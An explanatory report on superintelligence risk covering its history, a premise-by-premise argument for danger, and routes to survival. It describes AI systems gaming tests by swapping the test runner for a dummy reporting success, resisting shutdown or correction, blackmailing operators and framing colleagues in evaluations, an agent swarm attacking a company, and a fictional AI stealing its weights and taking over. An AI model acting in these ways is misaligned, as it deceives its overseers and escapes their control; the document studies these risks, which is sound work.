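# Superintelligence risk and whether catastrophe can be prevented in time

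## What the question asks, and where it came from

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system, or group of AI systems, that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but several leading AI companies have made it their stated goal. Some researchers think the attempt could end in human extinction, or in people permanently losing control of the world. Many people who accept most of this are still hopeful, because they think the people building these systems know the danger and will deal with it before it is too late. Alan Turing raised the worry in 1951, and by 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had framed it as a problem about time.

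### The basic terms

The definition of superintelligence is close to the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition launched in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. A group of systems can qualify even if no single member does. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026), Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the institute, gives the example of a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people.

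Human-level AI means a system that can do roughly what a competent person can do across the whole range of mental work, whereas a superintelligence has to beat the best people at nearly all of it, including research and strategy. Published definitions differ on how much "nearly all" covers. The institute's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" where the petition uses "essentially all". This matters because a system that beats people at most things may still need them for the rest, which gives people some leverage over it.

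Superintelligence is different from excelling at one task. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how AlphaGo Zero went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human. The program could only play Go, so nobody had to worry about what else it might do. The institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, doubts that AI will pause at a "human-level" stage. It expects weaker systems to have an odd mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong ones to fall well outside the human range. If so, there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that AI has matched people.

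Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. This excludes a great deal of serious harm from which people could recover. For example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei raises the scenario in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where his reasoning depends on distinguishing capability from alignment. Capability is what a system can do when it tries, whatever its goal. A system is aligned if its goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and misaligned otherwise. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to, and did little damage. Amodei argues that an equally misaligned but more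 capable swarm could have caused a disaster, so the limited damage is no evidence that the agents' goals were nearly right.

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely, such as a training method, monitoring, testing, security against theft, or a rule about when to release a model. When people say "the field" will cope, they mean AI companies, academic and independent safety researchers, outside evaluators who test models, and government institutes. Grouping them together obscures the fact that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who decides whether training goes ahead.

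### How developers make today's models

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Developers then set the weights in two broad stages.

Pretraining comes first. It is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and it gives the model its basic capabilities. Developers collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the true next token a probability p, its error on that token is −log p, which is zero for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The average error over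 N tokens is the loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

An automatic procedure called gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all of those changes at once, and repeats this an immense number of times. Learning grammar and facts lowers the loss. So does gaining some ability to reason, since the next line of a proof is hard to predict without following the proof. A related measure, perplexity, equals e raised to the power L, where L is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

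A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times. Each attempt gets a score from human raters, from a second model that imitates them, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the tasks are long and the model can run code or use a browser, this produces an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal.

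Developers choose the text, the tasks and the scoring rule, and training adjusts the model's weights toward whatever produces good scores. Nobody writes a goal into the system directly, and very different tendencies can produce the same scores. If the score is whether a program passes its tests, a model that reliably writes correct programs will do well, but so will a model that works out what the tests check and satisfies only that. Developers may be unable to tell the two apart during training. Companies do write documents describing the character they want a model to have, but these affect the model only through training and prompts, and the network is not bound to follow them. An engineer cannot look up the finished model's goals either, because the file contains only numbers. "Goal" here means only a stable tendency to bring about certain outcomes, and finding out which tendencies a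 model has takes experiments.

### Three claims in one reply

"Researchers know about the danger and will handle it in time" combines three claims that can be true or false separately: that superintelligence could be catastrophic, that researchers know this and are able to act, and that they can act before it is too late.

The questions of danger, awareness and timing call for different kinds of evidence. The danger has to be argued partly from principle, because superintelligence does not exist yet. Awareness is largely a matter of record, because people have said what they think, including some with the power to change course. Timing depends on how fast capability grows compared with how fast safeguards improve, and neither speed is easy to measure. It also depends on what people choose to do, so even a confident answer may hold only under some policies.

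Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, accepts that superintelligence is dangerous and that its builders know this, but he thinks that on the present course they will run out of time to prevent catastrophe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he commends Amodei for setting out his thinking and agrees that deliberate action could reduce the risk. But he does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence. In his view, getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, probably under an international agreement.

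Amodei's position changed during 2026, but only on timing. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he professed a deep belief in humanity's ability to prevail if it faced the risks squarely. By September he had concluded that investing in risk prevention was not enough and that capability had to grow more slowly so that prevention could keep up. His view of the danger, and of the good faith of the people working on it, had not obviously changed. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair as far as it goes, because even if we readily grant that careful work makes some difference, the claim that it will make enough difference soon enough needs a separate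 argument.

### From Turing to the company heads

Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) for a BBC radio discussion programme. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen one another's wits, so at some stage people should expect them to take control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another passage from the same year, in which Turing thought that humanity would feel greatly humbled even if people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

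*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that an off switch might not help, because people might not know when to use it. Wiener had seen checkers (draughts) programs that adjusted their strategy from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, beat the people who had programmed them. If such a machine also works faster than people can follow, its makers may not understand what it was doing until long after it has finished. Being able to stop it is then no help, because they lack the information they need to decide to do so. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand, because no signal reports where the limbs are.

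Wiener argued in his essay that if nobody can step in once a machine is running, the purpose put into it had better be the one people actually want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". This is essentially what is now called the alignment problem. He also wrote that human understanding of these machines should develop at the same pace as their performance. Most of the present argument about timing is over whether that is happening.

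I. J. Good, a British mathematician, added the possibility that the pace might change. A machine that could out-think people could also design better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote more bluntly that the outcome might be utopia or extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but did not explain how to do that.

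For decades afterwards the subject stayed on the margins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined scattered arguments into a single case. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and judged it markedly more rigorous and comprehensive than the earlier literature. Bostrom added a deadline to the question by arguing that people would need to solve the problem of control before the first superintelligence existed, since they might get only one attempt.

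The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 turned this into a research programme that mainstream computer scientists could publicly support. Its signatories asked for work on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, from the same programme, describes the intelligence that AI researchers had been pursuing as, roughly, the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. A system can be very good at all of these while pursuing almost any aim, which is why the signatories wanted separate research on the aim.

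Eight years later the people running the companies said publicly that they took the danger seriously. In March 2023 the institute published a letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind current AI, signed both, and recalls in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that chief executives of AI laboratories also signed the second. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's highest prize with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, publicly disagreed with both statements.

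*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported the call to prohibit superintelligence on 22 October 2025, the day it was made. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed the difference from 2023, when the request had been for a temporary pause. The new call was for a prohibition until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence would be built safely and controllably. More than 70,000 people have signed the petition, by the Future of Life Institute's own count. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, disputed the word "ban" in a comment that Hardin reproduces, and described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures. On either description, developers would have to show that a superintelligence was safe before building it, whereas previously critics had to show that it was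 dangerous.

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of two leading companies conceded that safeguards might not keep up on their own. After Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covered Amodei's follow-up on 30 November, and Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published a statement the same day. Much of their statement concerned how to slow down. According to NDTV Profit, they also wanted limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, a danger company heads had seldom described so plainly. If they are right, solving alignment in time would not be enough to ensure that people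 keep control.

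## Why a superintelligent system could be dangerous

The case for danger does not assume that a superintelligence would hate people, or that it would be conscious. In outline it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People can build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Those systems will pursue goals over long periods.
3. Present training methods do not reliably fix which goals.
4. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to resist correction.
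5. A system of this kind could overcome human resistance.
6. So building one with present methods risks catastrophe.

The conclusion is about a risk, so the premises do not have to be certain. If each is fairly likely, the danger is already serious. Some people make the much stronger claim that human extinction would be almost certain, which requires additional premises.

### Machines far beyond human ability

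The main reason to accept the first premise is that nothing seems special about the human level of intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Human brains also had to fit through the birth canal, which could not widen much without hindering upright walking. By contrast, a developer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

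None of this proves that the pattern will hold for science or strategy, and a transistor switching is not the same as a thought. But it would be strange if progress happened to stop at the ability of the best human scientists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, and Nate Soares, its president, agree in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the legal publication Lawfare, lists their reasons, including that no law of physics keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones. Companies also have strong profit motives to find out how capable AI can become.

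The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects to the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The published version ties this hypothesis to recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. He argues that its defenders assume growth rates they have not adequately supported.

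The mathematics shows why the assumption matters so much. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, treats the speed of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R, which he calls recalcitrance, measures how hard each further improvement is. If O stays constant while I doubles every 18 months, dI/dt is proportional to I, so R must be falling as 1/I. If the system then does the improving itself, so that O rises in proportion to I, dI/dt becomes proportional to I², and mathematically I reaches infinity in a finite time.

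Thorstad rejects the 18-month figure. According to a *Summary* of his paper, hardware improvements over the last fifty years have brought diminishing returns in intelligence, which suggests that R has been rising. If R rises in proportion to I, even a system that does all its own improvement gains only a constant amount of intelligence each year.

This is a good objection to an intelligence explosion, but the first premise does not depend on an explosion. It would still hold if a system took forty years to become vastly more capable than people. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes to the philosophical critics that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but defends the possibility of large, safety-relevant gains in a short time. Thorstad's argument is therefore relevant mostly to how much time people would have to notice and fix problems.

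### Goals over long periods

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. To finish a large engineering project, a system has to notice when a plan has failed, find another, and keep going until it gets the result. The institute's example is Stockfish, the top chess program. It has no feelings about winning, but it switches to another line of attack whenever an opponent blocks one, and it never eases off, whatever the opponent does.

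Stockfish also illustrates the opposing view. It plays relentlessly but never tries to stop anyone from closing the program, because its calculations cover only the board. A superintelligence might likewise be brilliant within each task and have no tendency to bring about anything once the task is over. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book in the magazine The Argument, criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for barely arguing against this possibility. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with them is about this point. Sceptics generally imagine a much better version of ChatGPT that answers questions superbly and has no further goals, and few expect people to build a hostile machine and then outsmart it.

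The reply rests mostly on commercial incentives. Companies want AI employees that can act independently wherever a human employee can, and they are spending billions of dollars to get them. Even answering a question can now involve drawing up a research plan, carrying it out and recovering from errors. The reviewer accepts this and points out that developers want to build more than a better chatbot. It therefore seems best to read the second premise as a prediction about what companies will choose to build. Customers will pay for systems that pursue long-term goals, even if intelligence doesn't require such goals.

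### How training could give a system the wrong goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, says that a superintelligence could in principle pursue any ultimate goal.

A system clever enough to outwit humanity would probably understand what people value, and perhaps what is right, but it would not necessarily act on that understanding. A skilled fraudster knows exactly what the victim hopes for and exploits it. Similarly, a model can pass an ethics test because the right answers score well, however it tends to behave otherwise. This argument shows only what is possible, though. A system could have terrible goals or excellent ones, depending on its training.

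Training can go wrong in two ways. The first is goal misspecification, in which the scoring rule rewards something other than what the developers want. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov describe training models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, one of which was to write a compression program. A natural test for such a program checks that the compressed output is short and that decompressing it recovers the original data. The trained models found a program that meets both conditions without compressing anything. Its compressor wrote the data to a file and returned a short string, and its decompressor ignored the string and read the data back from the file.

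Researchers call this reward hacking. A developer can forbid that trick, but the next one may be harder to foresee. Yudelson and Ivanov built one environment with many tests that a model could not overwrite or handle as special cases, hoping to force it to reason about each problem. GPT-OSS 120b, an open model from OpenAI, instead learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to developers having to compress a rich set of human values into a single score or a pass-or-fail check.

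In goal misgeneralisation, the scoring rule is fine but the system learns a different goal that earned the same scores during training. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users engaged. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed their book, retells the story in several versions. Suppose every training conversation is with a person. A tendency to engage people then earns the same scores as a tendency to engage any conversation partner, so the scores don't lead gradient descent to favour either one. The difference appears only when Mink is powerful enough to make artificial partners. In one version, it prefers them to real people, kills all humans, and talks forever to AIs it has designed to be delighted.

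Mink is fictional, and the book's main evidence that real minds turn out this way is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced a mix of drives, such as hunger and the desire for status. These served reproduction well enough until people invented contraception and junk food. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concludes that training will probably produce unpredictable stand-ins for the intended goal, which diverge from it as systems grow more capable.

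Kraus doubts the comparison with evolution because natural selection had no engineer who could pause it, check how things were going, try some clever test cases and make changes. AI companies can do all of this, and they also need to sell useful products and obey the law. This seems right, and it makes the analogy much too weak to support Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. The institute answers that tests measure behaviour, and a capable system with bad goals would behave well until it had a real opportunity to seize power. The Argument's reviewer notes that models already answer wide classes of questions in perfectly predictable ways, and finished the book as unsure as before about whether developers could shape an AI's goals well enough. Experiments on today's models can show whether training instils tendencies that nobody intended, but they cannot settle whether developers could shape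 a superintelligence's goals well enough.

### Experiments on misalignment from training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on a narrow set of examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning, appears outside the subject of that training, and reflects a genuine change in behaviour.

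Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, asked what happens when harmless examples dilute the bad ones, as they would if some bad data slipped into a company's training set. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers per question. The models looked almost fully aligned even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, with misaligned answers staying below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1.

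Next, the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to write each answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code examples. With only 20% insecure code in the training mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were now misaligned. In a separate experiment, they trained models on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to a person bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a person bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed this misalignment.

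Corrective training helped. When the researchers gave 10,000 examples of good behaviour to a GPT-4o they had trained purely on insecure code, the rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%. That low rate is a fair reason for optimism, but a developer who does not know which training examples were bad will not know which cues to test as triggers.

Training a model on insecure code is artificial. Reward hacking is more realistic because it arises from flaws in the tasks that developers already use. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. They told the model how it could cheat and rewarded it for passing the tests. In the runs where it learned to hack, it soon did so almost every time.

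They then scored each trained model on ten measures of misalignment, scaled so that higher is worse, and averaged the scores. Eight of the measures came from conversations with an automated auditor. The ninth tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop its operators from introducing a system that could detect misalignment, and the tenth tested whether it would fabricate a legal violation by a human colleague to expand its own role. The runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Their misalignment rose as the cheating began, while runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

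Jose and Stastny largely prevented the spread by adding an instruction during training that said reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still cheated, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that ordinary training text already links cheating with being a bad actor in general, and that the instruction breaks this link. The technique is called inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues found that some inoculated models became misaligned when a later prompt resembled the inoculation instruction, even if it had the opposite meaning.

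Jose and Stastny's other attempt went badly, and the result matters for the third premise. Before the coding tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Its answers then supported that view, even in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than any run without the documents. Its earlier answers were a poor guide to how later training would change it. The researchers used only one model and one set of tasks, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

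Other researchers have found much less. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether open models would reproduce an earlier result from Anthropic, where models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became broadly misaligned. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but their misalignment was patchy. One of the worst, a version of the small open model Olmo, framed its human colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general questions like Betley's. A control model that had no opportunity to cheat also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so cheating may not explain all of the misalignment.

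Yudelson and Ivanov tested GPT-OSS 120b and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, for misaligned behaviour after extensive reward hacking. Both models scored about zero on six tests, apart from one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. GPT-OSS would write "let's cheat" before cheating and behave normally elsewhere. Fine-tuning on bad examples, however, did make both models broadly misaligned. One possible explanation is that a model that repeats a few tricks comes to act like a cheat in general, while a model that needs many different tricks learns only the tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov admit that they arrived at this explanation somewhat after the fact, and that they may not have trained the models hard enough.

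*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight behaviours separately because two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may be misaligned in entirely different ways. For example, a model that gives reckless advice poses a different problem from one that sabotages its overseers.

Together, the experiments support the third premise as stated. Developers cannot yet predict well how a given piece of training will change a model's behaviour in other contexts, and standard tests can miss harmful changes. The experiments do not show that training usually produces bad goals. None has produced a model with a stable, long-term aim of its own, because they consist of short answers and staged scenarios.

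### Reasons to gain resources and resist correction

An unintended goal could make a system dangerous even if the goal sounds harmless, as most do. A machine that cares about conversation partners, for example, might still threaten people. The proposed reason is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give a system similar reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares this to driving, where people have many destinations but almost all of them need to stop for fuel.

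Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that even a robot built only to play chess would try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute applies the same reasoning to attempts to correct a system by changing its goal. The old goal will probably go unmet after the change, so a system that pursues that goal has a reason to prevent the change.

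A little decision theory shows how far this goes. Let a be the probability that the system achieves its goal if it accepts shutdown or correction. Let b be the probability if it resists successfully, c the probability if it resists and fails, and s its chance of success. If it cares only about the goal, it does better by resisting when

s × b + (1 − s) × c > a

With a = 0.3, b = 0.9 and c = 0.1, a system does better by resisting once s exceeds 25%. A weak system with a 5% chance of success would cooperate, but a system with the same goal would resist once it was capable enough to pass that threshold. This is one reason people who fear superintelligence are not much reassured by obedient chatbots. But if a is as high as b, a system has no reason to resist at any level of capability. That could be true of a system whose goal is modest and nearly complete, or one whose goal includes accepting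 correction. Instrumental convergence therefore depends on how many goals make b much larger than a.

Bostrom argued that instrumental convergence gives reason to expect existential catastrophe as the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tests this argument by asking what standard decision theory implies for an agent whose desires are random. He finds that such an agent is biased towards keeping its desires, as Bostrom thought, and also towards choices that leave less to chance.

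A third bias, towards actions that open up more choices later, works against the preference for predictability. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room with three more doors, each with its own outcome. If the agent's desires are random, its favourite of the four outcomes lies in the room three times out of four, so it will usually go in. But if the door inside the room is chosen at random, the agent can expect only an average of the three outcomes, which is seldom the best thing on offer. Gaining power usually brings both more options and more uncertainty. In a discussion of his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

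This is a long way from catastrophe by default. The natural reply is that nobody will build a superintelligence with random desires. Developers will train systems to get results in the world, such as running companies and making discoveries, and money and computing power help with nearly all of those. Gallow anticipated this objection and asked critics to say which distribution of desires he should use instead. That is a fair challenge to both sides. Developers also train systems to accept correction, and if that training works, it closes the gap between a and b.

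Even the claim that a rational agent would want to keep its goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The argument is roughly that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never neglects a goal it still has. But the inequality above concerns an agent choosing now, with its current goal, and for that agent a future change of goal is a disadvantage like any other. Whether a superintelligence would plan this way is an empirical question that logic alone probably can't settle.

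Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a related problem. Instrumental convergence arguments assume that resources promote a goal, and Sharadin shows that they therefore need an account of what promoting a goal is. If anything that makes achieving a goal more likely promotes it, then almost everything is a resource, but a system may have only a trivial reason to pursue it. The fourth premise requires a reason strong enough to outweigh the risks of a fight with humanity. It seems plausible that a system with ambitious, open-ended goals would have such a reason, but much less plausible that one with modest goals would.

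### Whether people could stop it

A system with bad goals and reasons to resist correction is dangerous only if it can overcome human opposition. As a lower bound on a superintelligence, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In a week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. The institute concedes that their progress would not speed up by the same factor, because experiments take time. It expects such a system to get around this limit by planning carefully, as the designers of space probes do, and by using very small machines or engineered microbes to run experiments quickly.

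The Argument's reviewer says that being a parent makes this premise easy to accept. A five-year-old who wants to lock a parent in a bedroom and eat ice cream will make a plan that the parent can easily defeat, because the child does not know what it would take to trap an adult. People trying to contain a much more intelligent system would be in the child's position.

Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base much of their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) on this distinction. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can limit how much of it an AI system gets, however intelligent it is. A parent who really is locked in a room without a phone faces most of the same limits as anyone else would.

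In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of its own weights, starts a pandemic through biological laboratories, and takes over the world. Kraus thinks people could have stopped Sable at several points in the story. Better security could protect the weights and the laboratories. Cheap, fast language models could read everything a more powerful system writes and look for signs of scheming. There could also be billions of other capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists, and many of them might help prevent a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people will not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents could collude. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent collusion on that scale.

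Intelligence is not the same as power, but this distinction gives less protection than it seems to, because people hand over power voluntarily. Developers build AI to have large effects in the world, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute observes, and they give it the access this requires. According to Astral Codex Ten, sceptics around 2005 insisted that nobody would be stupid enough to let an advanced AI use the internet. The Argument's reviewer grants that security experts might design a perfect containment plan but doubts that anyone would follow it, since people already run AI-written code on their own computers without checking it. So whether the fifth premise is true depends partly on how people behave. It is likely to be true if companies keep connecting capable systems to everything, and less likely if they hold back.

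### A serious risk or near-certain extinction

The five premises provide reasonable support for a serious risk. All of them face respectable objections, and some of these, such as Gallow's, rule out confident claims about what would happen by default. But none of the objections shows that any premise is unlikely. Dismissing the risk altogether requires being very sure that at least one premise is false, and critics do not usually claim to be.

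Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Every step in their argument has to be close to certain, because five independent steps at 90% each leave a probability of only about 59%. Their conclusion also depends on several further claims.

A misaligned superintelligence might take control but let people go on living, which would still be a catastrophe in the sense used here, but not extinction. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this point and compare AI systems to states. A state may seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor, because it gives at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Another hope comes from economics, where Ricardo's law of comparative advantage implies that a superior party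 can still gain by trading with an inferior one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading. People did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived. It adds that a system could kill everyone without meaning to, for instance if its industry grew so quickly that waste heat made the planet uninhabitable. This reply is strong if the system cares nothing about people, but weaker if training leaves even a small concern for them, as Cappelen and colleagues suggest it might, because a very powerful system could keep humanity alive with little effort.

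Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that every existing plan to prevent the disaster will fail. They compare aligning a superintelligence to three unforgiving kinds of engineering. Engineers cannot repair a space probe after launch, a nuclear reactor can go out of control faster than its operators can react, and a computer's defences have to survive an intelligent attacker. Kraus finds these comparisons informative but inconclusive, because other analogies point the other way. Nuclear weapons, for example, were developed from lethal explosives, whereas the precursors of superintelligence so far are fairly harmless chat assistants. His first unsettled question, how hard alignment is, therefore stays open. The most important plan they need to rule out is using weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. They think any system clever enough to help would be too dangerous to trust, which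 may be true, but Kraus cannot see how they know it.

His second question is whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and the doubts about power and access apply fully here. A real chance of takeover is enough to make the risk serious, but extinction is nearly certain only if security, monitoring and rival systems almost never work.

The third question is what happens before a superintelligence exists. In the Sable scenario, the developers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and nobody suspects an AI when the plague begins. Kraus considers this unrealistic even now. Before then, AI could cause job losses, scams and perhaps bioterrorism, and an alarmed public might demand action. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity responds badly to shocks. They also assume a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first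 ones strong enough to kill everyone, so people would get only one attempt. Kraus thinks they don't explain why the break would be so sharp.

Much of the disagreement over the book is about whether to wait for better evidence. The Argument's reviewer describes a camp that wants to study AI more closely as it grows more powerful, and to support strict regulation if the worst fears prove right. Yudkowsky responds that if a plane has a 50-50 chance of crashing, you ground it before the engineers run their tests. This is a good argument, but it doesn't depend on extinction being nearly certain, since many people would ground the plane even if the chance of a crash were far below 50%. The reviewer thinks the book proves less than its title claims, but still concludes that nobody should be building superintelligence.

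## Which routes to survival depend on acting in time

Even if the risk of catastrophe is serious, humanity could survive in several ways, some of which require no action. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four. AI may never become powerful enough to destroy humanity because the science is too hard. Humanity may ban the research. Powerful systems may have goals that give them no reason to destroy people. Or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason. Humanity survives if any one of these works out.

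Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and define survival fairly broadly. They would count it as survival if AI systems governed the world but left people free in their private lives. In this report, that outcome is a catastrophe because people would have permanently lost control, so their figures leave out some of the bad outcomes.

### Four routes and their deadlines

If AI stalls for technical reasons, humanity survives whether or not researchers understand the danger. The main reason to doubt that it will stall is its recent progress and the talent and money behind it. Some critics think that scaling up language models will never produce general intelligence, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that this argument may apply more to the next few decades than to the next few millennia. The stall would also have to come early, because millions of roughly human-level AIs in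 charge of much of the economy and many weapons could threaten humanity even if none of them was a superintelligence.

A ban requires governments and companies to act before anyone builds a system powerful enough to destroy humanity. They may have less time than that, because AI gets harder to give up as economies come to rely on it. Somebody would have to persuade the people in charge, though safety researchers would not have to solve any technical problem. The main difficulty is that developers are in a race. Each stands to gain a great deal by winning and shares the risk with everyone else, and if one stops, its rivals carry on. A ban that allowed present systems and prohibited stronger ones would also need a clear line between them, which may not exist.

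AI could end up with harmless goals by luck, but otherwise this route depends on alignment research. That research has to succeed before AI reaches the point of no return, the capability level beyond which people can no longer repair a failure of safeguards. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would be good enough. The main difficulty is instrumental convergence, which could set even a system like that against people. Companies also train AI workers to help one business beat another, so their work involves some conflict with people. Cappelen and colleagues add that one harmless system would not end the danger. If a brilliant AI flew off into space, companies would build another that stayed and did useful work. Developers would face the same deadline again with each more powerful system.

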